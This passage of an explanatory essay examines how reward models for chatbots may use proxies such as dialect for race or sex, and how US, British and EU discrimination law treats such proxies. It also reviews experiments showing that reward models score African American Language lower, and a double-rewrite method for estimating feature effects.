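If the letter never mentioned the author's race, the annotators saw only the text, so the model can respond to whatever influenced them without inferring race. It may well learn to penalise dialect, but it would be copying the annotators' penalty on dialect, not using dialect as a substitute for race.

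A reward model can also use proxies for the annotators' own group. In PRISM, people rated answers to prompts they had written themselves. If their tastes vary with race, and the style of their prompts correlates with race, the model can improve its predictions by using style as a proxy for race. Data on each person's stated preferences would often be a more direct guide to their tastes. When hired annotators rate answers to strangers' prompts, the model cannot infer anything about the annotator from the text.

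Prince and Schwarcz recommend a correction that an economics paper by Pope and Sydnor set out in 2011. The developer trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that no other feature has to stand in for it, and then gives everyone the population average of the attribute when the model is used. In the letters example, training recovers $2q - g - 1.5d$. Setting $g$ to 0.5 for everyone leaves

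$$2q - 0.5 - 1.5d$$

This removes the extra penalty of 0.55 that dialect gained as a substitute and keeps the original penalty of 1.5. The gap between the groups falls from 1.02 to 0.75.

The remaining penalty shows why a purely statistical test is not enough. If annotators dislike the dialect, or the people they imagine speaking it, they will also mark down white authors who write in it. Dialect then predicts their choices just as well after controlling for the author's actual race, so it passes the test. But this shows only that annotators reacted to the dialect, which does not justify giving a user a worse answer.

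The same difficulty affects another proposal from Prince and Schwarcz, that firms should offer a plausible causal explanation for the features their models rely on most. A life insurer could explain why stained teeth predict an early death (they suggest smoking), but would struggle to do so for a hairstyle. With preference data, a bad feature such as dialect can easily pass this test, because it may really cause low ratings. For a reward model, the explanation has to concern what the user needs from the response, not just what annotators happened to reward.

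### Dialect, clarity and a women's college

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a personal statement for a laboratory job. One possible response is written in African American Language, explains the applicant's experience clearly, and mentions a degree from a women's college. The dialect, the clarity and the college could each change the score a reward model gives it.

Dialect carries a lot of information about race. The developer can test whether it changes the score by rewriting the statement in mainstream English, keeping the content, and scoring both versions under the same prompt. Whether there is an independent reason to penalize dialect depends on the request. If the user asked for formal mainstream English, a response in dialect ignored an instruction and should score lower. If the user wrote in African American Language and asked for a statement in their own voice, a penalty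 has no justification, and the mainstream version may deserve the lower score. The decision is harder when the user said nothing about style and is applying to an employer who probably expects mainstream English. A penalty might help that applicant get the job, but it would also build the employer's expectation into the reward model for everyone. It seems better to reward a response that offers both versions and lets the user choose.

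Clarity may also carry some group information, for instance if people write less clearly in a second language on average. It should still affect the score, because a reader has to understand the statement. But annotators may find their own dialect clearer. A developer can reduce this risk by asking readers, including some who speak the dialect, factual questions about the text instead of asking how clear it seems. If readers answer equally well for both versions, a difference in rated clarity is a penalty on dialect, and the developer should remove it.

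Mention of a women's college is a nearly perfect sign of sex, but it is rare. Suppose that half of all applicants are women, that 2% of the women's statements mention such a college, and that none of the men's do. The association measure from Datta and colleagues is then only 0.009, and replacing this detail with a random applicant's would change at most 2% of decisions. With thresholds of 0.05, their algorithm would miss it. Sharma's measure would be 100%, which would flag the cue under any setting of $B$, provided the sample contained enough such statements. The second approach is clearly better for this cue, because a low average does not reduce the harm to the few women affected.

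A degree from a women's college can justify a higher score because it shows what the applicant has studied, but the college's admissions policy is not a good reason to lower the score. The developer can separate the two effects by replacing the college with a coeducational one of similar standing that offers the same course. If the score rises, the model is penalising something other than the education.

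### Can anyone isolate a feature in a neural network?

A reward model spreads information across millions or billions of parameters, so no single line of code computes "women's college", and any one part may respond to dialect, formality and topic at once. Datta and colleagues concede that deep networks will need new methods. Their algorithm can miss a proxy made of many weak expressions, and large models would have too many expressions to search. They also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural requirements for proxy use, so they cannot simply ignore the model's internal structure.

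This objection is serious for searching inside the model, but much weaker for editing the text. A developer can rewrite a response in another dialect and measure the effect on the score without knowing which parameters produced it. This is close to the intervention $do(P=p)$ in the causal definition. Such edits can even expose the bank that hid its use of race. Its approval rates were equal, but moving a keen applicant from a white postcode to a Black one always loses them the loan, and the same move always wins a reluctant applicant the loan. An auditor who looks at keen and reluctant applicants separately will see the pattern.

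Developers can apply the standard to cues that someone can name and edit, but they cannot use it to certify that a reward model is free of proxies. Rewriting a text in another dialect may change its tone or length, so the developer needs people who speak the dialect to check the pairs. Testing cues one at a time can also miss an effect that appears only when several occur together, as with the 58 variables in the crime model. And nobody can edit a cue they haven't thought of, though a large unexplained gap between groups is a reason to keep looking.

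### Who decides what is justified?

The other objection is that calling a proxy "justified" presents a moral dispute as a technical procedure. Every definition above relies on somebody's judgement. Datta and colleagues assume an expert who gives the answers, Yeom and colleagues assume an exempt variable, and Kilbertus and colleagues assume a list of resolving variables. These judgements can be disputed. For example, Datta and colleagues note that US law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even when the two are highly correlated, because people choose their hairstyle, but many people would reject that reasoning.

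The people who make the judgement may also benefit from it. Sharma suggests that lenders set $B$ by looking at features they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. An industry's existing practices would then determine what counts as fair.

Defenders can fairly reply that the other two standards also require this judgement. A ban that covers only the attribute itself needs exceptions for requests where the attribute is relevant, and conditional parity needs a list of permitted characteristics. Judging proxies one by one at least breaks the dispute into smaller questions. Two people who disagree about whether "professional tone" is a good reason to penalise dialect may still agree that a reward model should follow an explicit request for mainstream English.

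Accuracy alone should not settle these questions. Prince and Schwarcz point out that some laws forbid using a trait even when it is predictive, because they are mainly meant to prevent particular outcomes for the protected group. An insurer might predict claims better by considering whether women have reported domestic abuse, but the law may still be meant to protect those women from higher premiums. To test a proposed reason for using a feature, we can ask whether the reason would still hold if the feature revealed nothing about the group. A reader's need to understand the instructions would pass this test, but annotators' preferences might not if what they disliked was the group they associated with the dialect.

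Before running the tests, the developer should write down each cue, the requests it applies to and the reason for using it. People who speak the dialects or belong to the groups concerned should help review the list. Some cues will remain in dispute, and for these the choice between the sceptical and the benevolent rule matters. The sceptical rule seems right when a reward model ranks job applicants, because a rejected applicant rarely learns what counted against them. For a general assistant, justifying every feature in advance would be impossible, so the benevolent rule is more practical, provided the developer looks for proxies rather than waiting for complaints.

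## What discrimination law says about proxies

Swap invariance resembles the ban on disparate treatment, because both depend on what happens when a person's group changes and nothing else does. But passing the swap test doesn't make a reward model legally safe, at least when somebody uses its scores to make decisions about people. US courts consider why a decision-maker chose a rule as well as what the rule does, and they have treated some rules that never mention race or sex as race or sex discrimination.

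### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII bars employers from discriminating against anyone "because of" race, sex or another protected attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read these words as a but-for test, under which an attribute is a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Most events have several such causes, so an employer can't escape liability by naming another reason that also mattered. Congress had already gone further in 1991 by making it unlawful for a protected attribute to be even one motivating factor in an employment decision.

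The result depends on what else stays fixed, though. Gerald Bostock lost a county job in Georgia after joining a gay softball league. If a man and a woman are both attracted to men and their employer fires only the man, sex made the difference. If the two employees are instead described as a gay man and a gay woman, the employer fires both, and exchanging "man" for "woman" changes nothing. In Bostock's case, the Supreme Court preferred the first comparison, which holds attraction to men fixed, and held that an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians discriminates against each because of sex.

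A reward model that gave "I'm a gay man" and "I'm a gay woman" the same low score would pass a test that swaps only the sex words. An employer who rejected applicants based on that score could still be discriminating by sex under *Bostock*. Swapping "gay" for "straight" would expose the problem, but only if the developer had included that pair in the test.

The Court also imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law, even if the employer deliberately avoids learning which word applies to each applicant. Not knowing the attribute is no defence when the feature is defined by it. Most proxies in text are much less closely tied to a protected attribute, and for those the legal question is the purpose for which they are used.

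### Knowing about an effect and wanting it

Massachusetts once gave military veterans an absolute preference for civil-service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, as its legislators knew. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), reasoning that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

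*Feeney* concerned the Constitution, which binds governments, but its distinction also matters for disparate treatment by private employers. Suppose a company knows that its reward model penalizes African American Language but keeps using the model to rank applicants because retraining is expensive. The company is acting in spite of the effect. It would be acting because of the effect if it kept the penalty to hold down the number of Black applicants. The reward model could be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not distinguish them by examining its scores.

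Courts usually have to infer discriminatory purpose from circumstances. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court listed what could count as evidence, including the size of the effect, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said. It found too little evidence in this case to prove a racial motive. For a reward model, comparable evidence might be an email about an audit result, or a decision to skip a test that the company runs on every other model.

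Deliberately using a proxy for a protected attribute counts as disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old employee shortly before his pension rights vested. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, so firing someone over a pension is not automatically age discrimination, but it would be if the company had targeted pension status because it assumed these employees were likely to be older. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), Hawaii had restricted voting in a state election to descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778, and the Court called ancestry a proxy for race. The bank in Datta and colleagues' example, which uses postcodes to pick out white applicants, would lose under the same principle.

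The harder case is a reward model that has unintentionally learned to react to the word "Black". Good intentions do not excuse an explicit rule. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure to protect their future children, and the Court still called this sex discrimination. An accurate generalization about a group does not excuse such a rule either. Los Angeles had required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average, and it lost in *Manhart* (1978). If a court treats the learned penalty as a rule that the employer applies, these precedents weigh strongly against the employer. If the court treats it as an accident the employer didn't know about, the applicant will probably have to rely on disparate impact.

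### How closely the two standards match

Swap invariance is stricter than the law in some respects. It flags a 0.1 drop in a score even if nobody's rank changes, whereas a Title VII plaintiff must show some harm to a term or condition of employment. A violation of swap invariance doesn't require a discriminatory purpose. Swap invariance also forbids distinctions that statutes allow. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law on discrimination in lending, lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that really require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but never a particular race.

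Swap tests are looser than disparate-treatment law in how they treat proxies. A developer who used dialect as a proxy in order to exclude Black applicants could pass every swap test and still be liable for disparate treatment. Passing is evidence only about whether the swapped words affected the outcome, and causation is only one part of a disparate-treatment claim. Failing is stronger evidence, because an employer would struggle to explain why the word "Black" should lower an applicant's rank.

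### British and European law need no intent

In the United Kingdom and the European Union, the equivalent of disparate treatment is direct discrimination, and a claimant need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). To help pensioners, the council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

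"Has reached pensionable age" contains no word for sex, so swapping such words would not reveal a problem with the rule, even though the criterion had the sex distinction built into it. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly about pregnancy in *Dekker* (1990). Refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination because only women can be refused for that reason, although most women are not pregnant at any given time.

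Neighbourhoods are harder to classify. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, out of customers' reach, but under two metres up elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the district's ethnic make-up was the reason for the policy, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it was. Evidence that the company thought of tampering as a Roma problem would support that finding. The complainant, a shopkeeper, was not Roma, but the Court allowed her claim because she had suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. The Court did not say that treating a mostly Roma district differently is always direct discrimination.

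*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that lawyers have been too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. The classification matters because direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, except when it is based on age, so an employer could not defend using a proxy on the grounds that it made predictions more accurate. One of the paper's examples is Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges.

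British courts have often looked for an exact match between a criterion and a protected group when deciding whether discrimination is direct. Attendance at a women's college isn't an exact match for being a woman, since most women never attended one. *Dekker* suggests that penalizing attendance could still be direct discrimination, because everyone harmed is a woman, just as everyone refused a job for pregnancy is. A penalty on African American Language would normally be indirect discrimination, because some white people speak it and many Black people do not.

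Indirect discrimination covers neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had failed a promotion test at higher rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. This rule is useful for people harmed by a neural network, because the reason for its output may also be unknown.

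### Effects without intent in the United States

Disparate impact is the nearest US equivalent. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

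Congress wrote disparate impact theory into Title VII in 1991, after the Supreme Court had made disparate impact cases harder to win. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the issue with any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

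The letters example shows how a reward model could fail. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 in both groups, and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off that half of the mainstream letters reach. Under the score $2q - 1.5d$, about 22.7% of dialect letters reach it. Dialect appears in 60% of group B's letters and 10% of group A's, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is

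$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.227}{0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.227} \approx \frac{0.336}{0.473} \approx 0.71$$

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. With the refitted weight of −2.05 on dialect and a cut-off chosen the same way, the ratio falls to 0.63. Both scores pass the swap test.

The applicant must identify the practice responsible, but the 1991 statute lets a court analyse a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated. The employer would then have to justify the score as a whole, even if nobody can point to the part of the neural network that penalises dialect. In this example dialect has nothing to do with quality, so the applicant could propose the alternative score $2q$, which selects better letters and gives both groups the same selection rate.

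### What federal agencies still enforce

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to deprioritize enforcement and, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the theory. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect has varied with how much of each rule is in statute rather than in agency regulations.

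Agencies had the most freedom under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court has read the statute to prohibit only intentional discrimination, and the ban on disparate impact came from agency regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed that ban from its regulations on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect. Private individuals could not sue under those regulations after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the main change is that the department will no longer bring such cases. The Department of Transportation adopted a matching rule, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued its own in July 2026.

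The CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The CFPB now reads the Act as prohibiting only disparate treatment, because the Act has no language about effects, such as Title VII's "otherwise adversely affect". Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic.

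This wording covers a lender who picks postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but it doesn't obviously cover one whose model arrives at the same postcodes without the lender choosing them. If the lender discovers the pattern and keeps using the model, the outcome may depend on the distinction in *Feeney* between intending an effect and merely knowing about it, because the word "applied" allows for an intention that arises after the model is built. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the Fair Housing Act and state lending laws may still impose disparate-impact liability, so a mortgage lender gains less from the change than a credit-card company.

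Two non-profit groups and two firms that test lending models for discrimination challenged the rule in court in May 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs*, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have required proof of intent. The CFPB replies that the phrase refers to motive, not effects. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the judge scheduled written arguments from September to December 2026 and that the plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction. The rule therefore stayed in force during the case.

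Title VII is the most important of these laws for hiring and the hardest for the executive branch to change. The Justice Department set out its position in a June 2026 Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion would change each step of the burden-shifting test so that disparate impact covers only practices reflecting a likelihood of intentional discrimination.

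An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar selection procedures would have a presumption in their favour. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost. The employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

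An employer could defend the dialect penalty on the letters by saying that it values a professional tone. That would probably satisfy the relaxed version of business necessity, even without evidence that tone affects the work. The last step still has some force, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an alternative with no disadvantages supports an inference of discrimination. An employer who sees proof that $2q$ selects better letters at the same cost, and keeps the penalty, would be exposed to liability even under this reading.

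The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The analogy is plausible, but the text of Title VII gives it less support. In 1991 Congress put the burden of proving business necessity on employers, and "necessity" normally means more than convenience. The opinion also has to explain why the Court upheld the claim in *Griggs* after the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and it does so by pointing to the company's history of segregation.

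Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) adds that private plaintiffs can still sue. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, because a different statute governs it and age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. Employers take a considerable risk if they stop checking a reward model because federal officials have lost interest in disparate impact.

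Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Rescinding them would remove a convenient benchmark, but courts could still compare selection rates under the statute.

### States and the European AI Act

Several states have moved the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated tools for hiring as well as housing and lending. A developer whose model ranks applicants in New Jersey must therefore plan for disparate-impact claims, regardless of the Justice Department's position.

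Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. An employer could argue that it uses zip codes to estimate commutes rather than as a proxy, as Evolv might have. A reward model may also never receive a zip code but respond to the name of a high school, which reveals almost the same information. The ban on discriminatory effects matters more for a model like that.

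California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. They also make anti-bias testing relevant to claims and defences, including how recent and thorough it was and how the employer responded to the results. A good dialect audit could help an employer defend itself, unless it found a penalty that nobody fixed, in which case it would help the applicant.

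The EU's AI Act supplements discrimination law with duties of prevention. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems used in hiring.

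Preference comparisons are training data, so these duties cover a reward model inside a hiring system. The Act requires much less of developers of general-purpose models. They must document how they obtained and selected training data, including any methods for detecting identifiable biases, but the Act sets no rule about scores for dialect.

### Is it lawful to correct a proxy effect?

Opponents of disparate impact argue that it forces employers to discriminate, because the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to adjust results by race. A developer who repairs a reward model can be accused of doing the same. In *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters case, the Supreme Court required an employer to have strong evidence of disparate-impact liability before taking race-based action to avoid it. But the Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone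 has a fair opportunity. Fixing a scoring model before it has ranked anybody is therefore much safer legally than throwing out a ranking because of the race of the people at the top.

How the correction works matters too. The table applies US employment law to the scores from the letters example.

| Correction | Reads group membership when scoring? | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the penalty on group B, leaving $2q - 1.5d$ | No | Ends an explicit difference in treatment |
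| Delete the dialect penalty too, leaving $2q$ | No | Safest if the reason is that dialect is irrelevant to the job |
| Reward dialect to offset a gap in quality, as in $2q + 0.8d$ | No | Vulnerable if the purpose is to change the racial balance |
| Add a bonus for group B, as in $2q + 0.75g - 1.5d$ | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| Rank applicants within their own group | Yes | Disparate treatment |

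The last two corrections probably also break a rule in the 1991 Act that forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This would rule out Silva's score, which measures people's standing within their own group. It also creates a problem for causal counterfactual fairness in general, because a predictor that needs someone's race as an input to remove the influence of race treats that person differently by race.

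The correction that Prince and Schwarcz recommend is less open to legal challenge. It includes group membership in training but then scores every applicant using the same average value for that variable, so two applicants with identical letters get identical scores. This seems to fall within what *Ricci* allows at the design stage, though a court might still object to the use of race in training.

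The Supreme Court made racial preferences harder to defend in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), which struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, provided that any credit goes to the courage or ability it shows. If an admissions office used a reward model to rank essays, the model could lawfully reward an applicant's persistence in the face of discrimination, but not the mere statement that the applicant is Black.

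SFFA involved explicit racial preferences, and a neutral rule chosen for its racial effect raises a different problem. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for the top students at every middle school. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the policy. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito.

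A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, and the appeals court's ruling binds only some states. The Office of Legal Counsel, citing the dissent, considers even neutral changes intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. If that is right, a company could lawfully delete the reward model's dialect penalty because it rejects good letters, but not to raise group B's share to a target.

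This does not make it unlawful to compare groups in an audit. The audit denies nobody a job, and the opinion itself accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Still, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. It is sounder to test, and to correct only the penalties that neither the job nor the user's request justifies. A developer who records a reason for each cue in advance, as the justification standard requires, will also have better evidence of purpose than one who tunes the model until the group averages match.

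### Who answers for a reward model?

Most employers buy their screening software, so an applicant may want to sue the company that built it. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after many rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which employers traditionally do themselves.

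Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin extended the case in June 2026. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs are outside the state, because the company allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

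In her other ruling, Lin refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A gap can be a sign of illness even if the CV doesn't mention a disability. Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. Blindness to those traits may not be an adequate defence here, because the Act expressly covers standards that have a discriminatory effect.

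These rulings allow the claims to go ahead, but do not establish that the software discriminates or that every company in the supply chain is an agent. A vendor that uses a reward model to rank applicants for an employer is much like Workday. A laboratory that publishes a reward model for anyone to download is less like Workday, since it rejects no applicants and may not know that an employer is using the model. California's regulations support the same distinction, because they define an agent by whether it performs a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated system. The employer remains responsible in either case.

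Responsibility is much harder to assign when a reward model is only used to train a chatbot. Title VII covers employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, but a training score is not a decision about any of these. If a reward model scores different career advice highest for Lakisha and Emily, the developer has not made a hiring decision about either of them. The score becomes legally important once somebody uses the policy, or the reward model itself, to help make a decision that one of these laws governs.

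Other laws may apply to the chatbot as a service. A federal statute from 1866 guarantees the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. It could protect paying subscribers, but they would have to prove intent and but-for causation. California bans discrimination by business establishments, but plaintiffs there usually have to prove intent too. Britain's Equality Act goes further, because it covers the quality of services offered to the public and includes indirect discrimination. If a chatbot refused to answer a Black user in London who asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?" but answered the same question in mainstream English, the user might have a claim against the provider. The claim would be about the refusals, and the reward model's scores would be evidence of what caused them.

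## Evidence that reward models respond to proxies

A claim over such refusals would need evidence that dialect itself changed the scores. Researchers test for this by writing the same message in two varieties of English, with no mention of race, and comparing the results. Mire and colleagues did this with 17 public reward models. On one set of texts, every model scored African American Language lower than mainstream English. On another, nine models scored it higher and six scored it lower.

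### Three experiments on dialect

Most of their texts come from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. After removing items that contained code, they translated the remaining 1,843 into African American Language with two sets of rules. One set changes grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other respells words to reflect pronunciation. Other researchers had developed both sets and had speakers of the dialect check them. The speakers found each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate and rated respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

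In the first experiment, Mire and colleagues translated each prompt and both of its responses, then checked how often the models still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average drop of 4. The drop was statistically significant in 12 models.

Accuracy is an indirect measure of a dialect penalty. Suppose the better response leads by $m$ points in mainstream English, and translation costs it $k_b$ points and the worse response $k_w$ points. The new lead is

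$$m - (k_b - k_w)$$

Translation can change the ranking only if it lowers the better response's score more, because an equal penalty on both responses cancels out. This may explain the iPhone PIN example. A model called Matter scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English but below it after translation. The translation rules altered words throughout the refusal, which is several sentences long, but had no words to alter in "1234". The model may have penalised the altered wording without misjudging the request. A chatbot that refused in mainstream English would not incur that penalty.

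The second experiment compared how the models scored the same content in the two varieties. Mire and colleagues report the gap as an effect size, which is the average difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. All 17 models scored the translated texts lower, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03.

The third experiment is the most informative about training because it kept the prompt fixed and varied only the dialect of the response, so any constant that the prompt adds to the scores cancels. Every model scored the mainstream English response higher, by 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was in mainstream English and by 0.34 to 0.85 when it was in African American Language. The gap was smaller with the African American Language prompt in 13 models, but never by more than 0.11. Training on these scores would push a policy towards mainstream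 English whichever variety the user writes in.

That is not necessarily a fault, because someone may write in one variety of English and want to read answers in another. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

### Why human-written texts gave a different result

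Mire and colleagues repeated the second experiment on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs consisted of a tweet in African American Language and a crowd worker's rewrite of it in mainstream English. The table shows five of the models. A positive effect size means the mainstream version scored higher.

| Model | Change in accuracy after translation (points) | Effect size, machine-translated texts | Effect size, human-written texts |
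|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | −2 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias-8B | −5 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The first two drops in accuracy are not significant. RM-Mistral had the largest penalty on translated text but lost almost no accuracy, as one would expect if the penalty lowered the scores of both responses by about the same amount.

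Mire and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to the tweets, which are unlike the text that reward models normally score. The tweets also came without prompts, so the researchers left the prompt empty, and it is unclear how that affects the scores. The type of model may matter too. The three largest effects in favour of African American Language came from models trained by direct preference optimization, which have no separate scoring layer and whose score depends on how much more likely training has made a text. But Qwen1.5-7B-Chat was trained the same way and had the largest effect in the other direction.

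The translations are another likely cause. In one response, the rules turned "each other" into "eat otha", "diversity" into "divusity" and "down" into "don". These look more like errors than dialect, and a reward model could give them lower scores, as it would any garbled text.

Mire and colleagues also ran a dialect classifier on their texts, and its results support this suspicion. Translation raised the average probability of African American Language in the better responses only from 6% to 10%. The human-written dialect texts averaged 39%, compared with 19% for their mainstream versions. The texts with more dialect therefore produced weaker and more mixed effects, which is hard to explain if dialect alone lowered the scores. However, the classifier was trained on tweets and may miss dialect in longer, more formal writing.

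The RewardBench pairs were also made by rewriting mainstream text into dialect, whereas most of the human-written pairs were made by rewriting dialect into mainstream text. If reward models penalise damage from rewriting, the first set will overstate the penalty for dialect and the second will tend to understate it. There is good evidence that many of these models react to dialect, but much weaker evidence that all of them penalise it.

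### Rewriting twice

A rewrite meant to change one feature of a text usually changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the sentiment of a response. Anyone who compares the original with the rewrite will then mistake the effect of the corrected typos for an effect of sentiment.

Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewrites. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ without the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. For a response that had the feature to begin with, the estimated effect is

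$$\delta = r\big(x,\, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

To see why this helps, suppose the score is a sum $f(w) + g(\xi)$, where $w$ is the feature and $\xi$ is everything else that rewriting may disturb. Let $\xi_0$ belong to the original, $\xi_1$ to the first rewrite and $\xi_2$ to the second. The two methods then give

$$\text{one rewrite: } f(1) - f(0) + g(\xi_0) - g(\xi_1)$$
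$$\text{two rewrites: } f(1) - f(0) + g(\xi_2) - g(\xi_1)$$

In the first line, the original's typos remain in $\xi_0$ and bias the answer. In the second, both texts have been through the rewriter. If the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution in both directions, the last two terms cancel on average.

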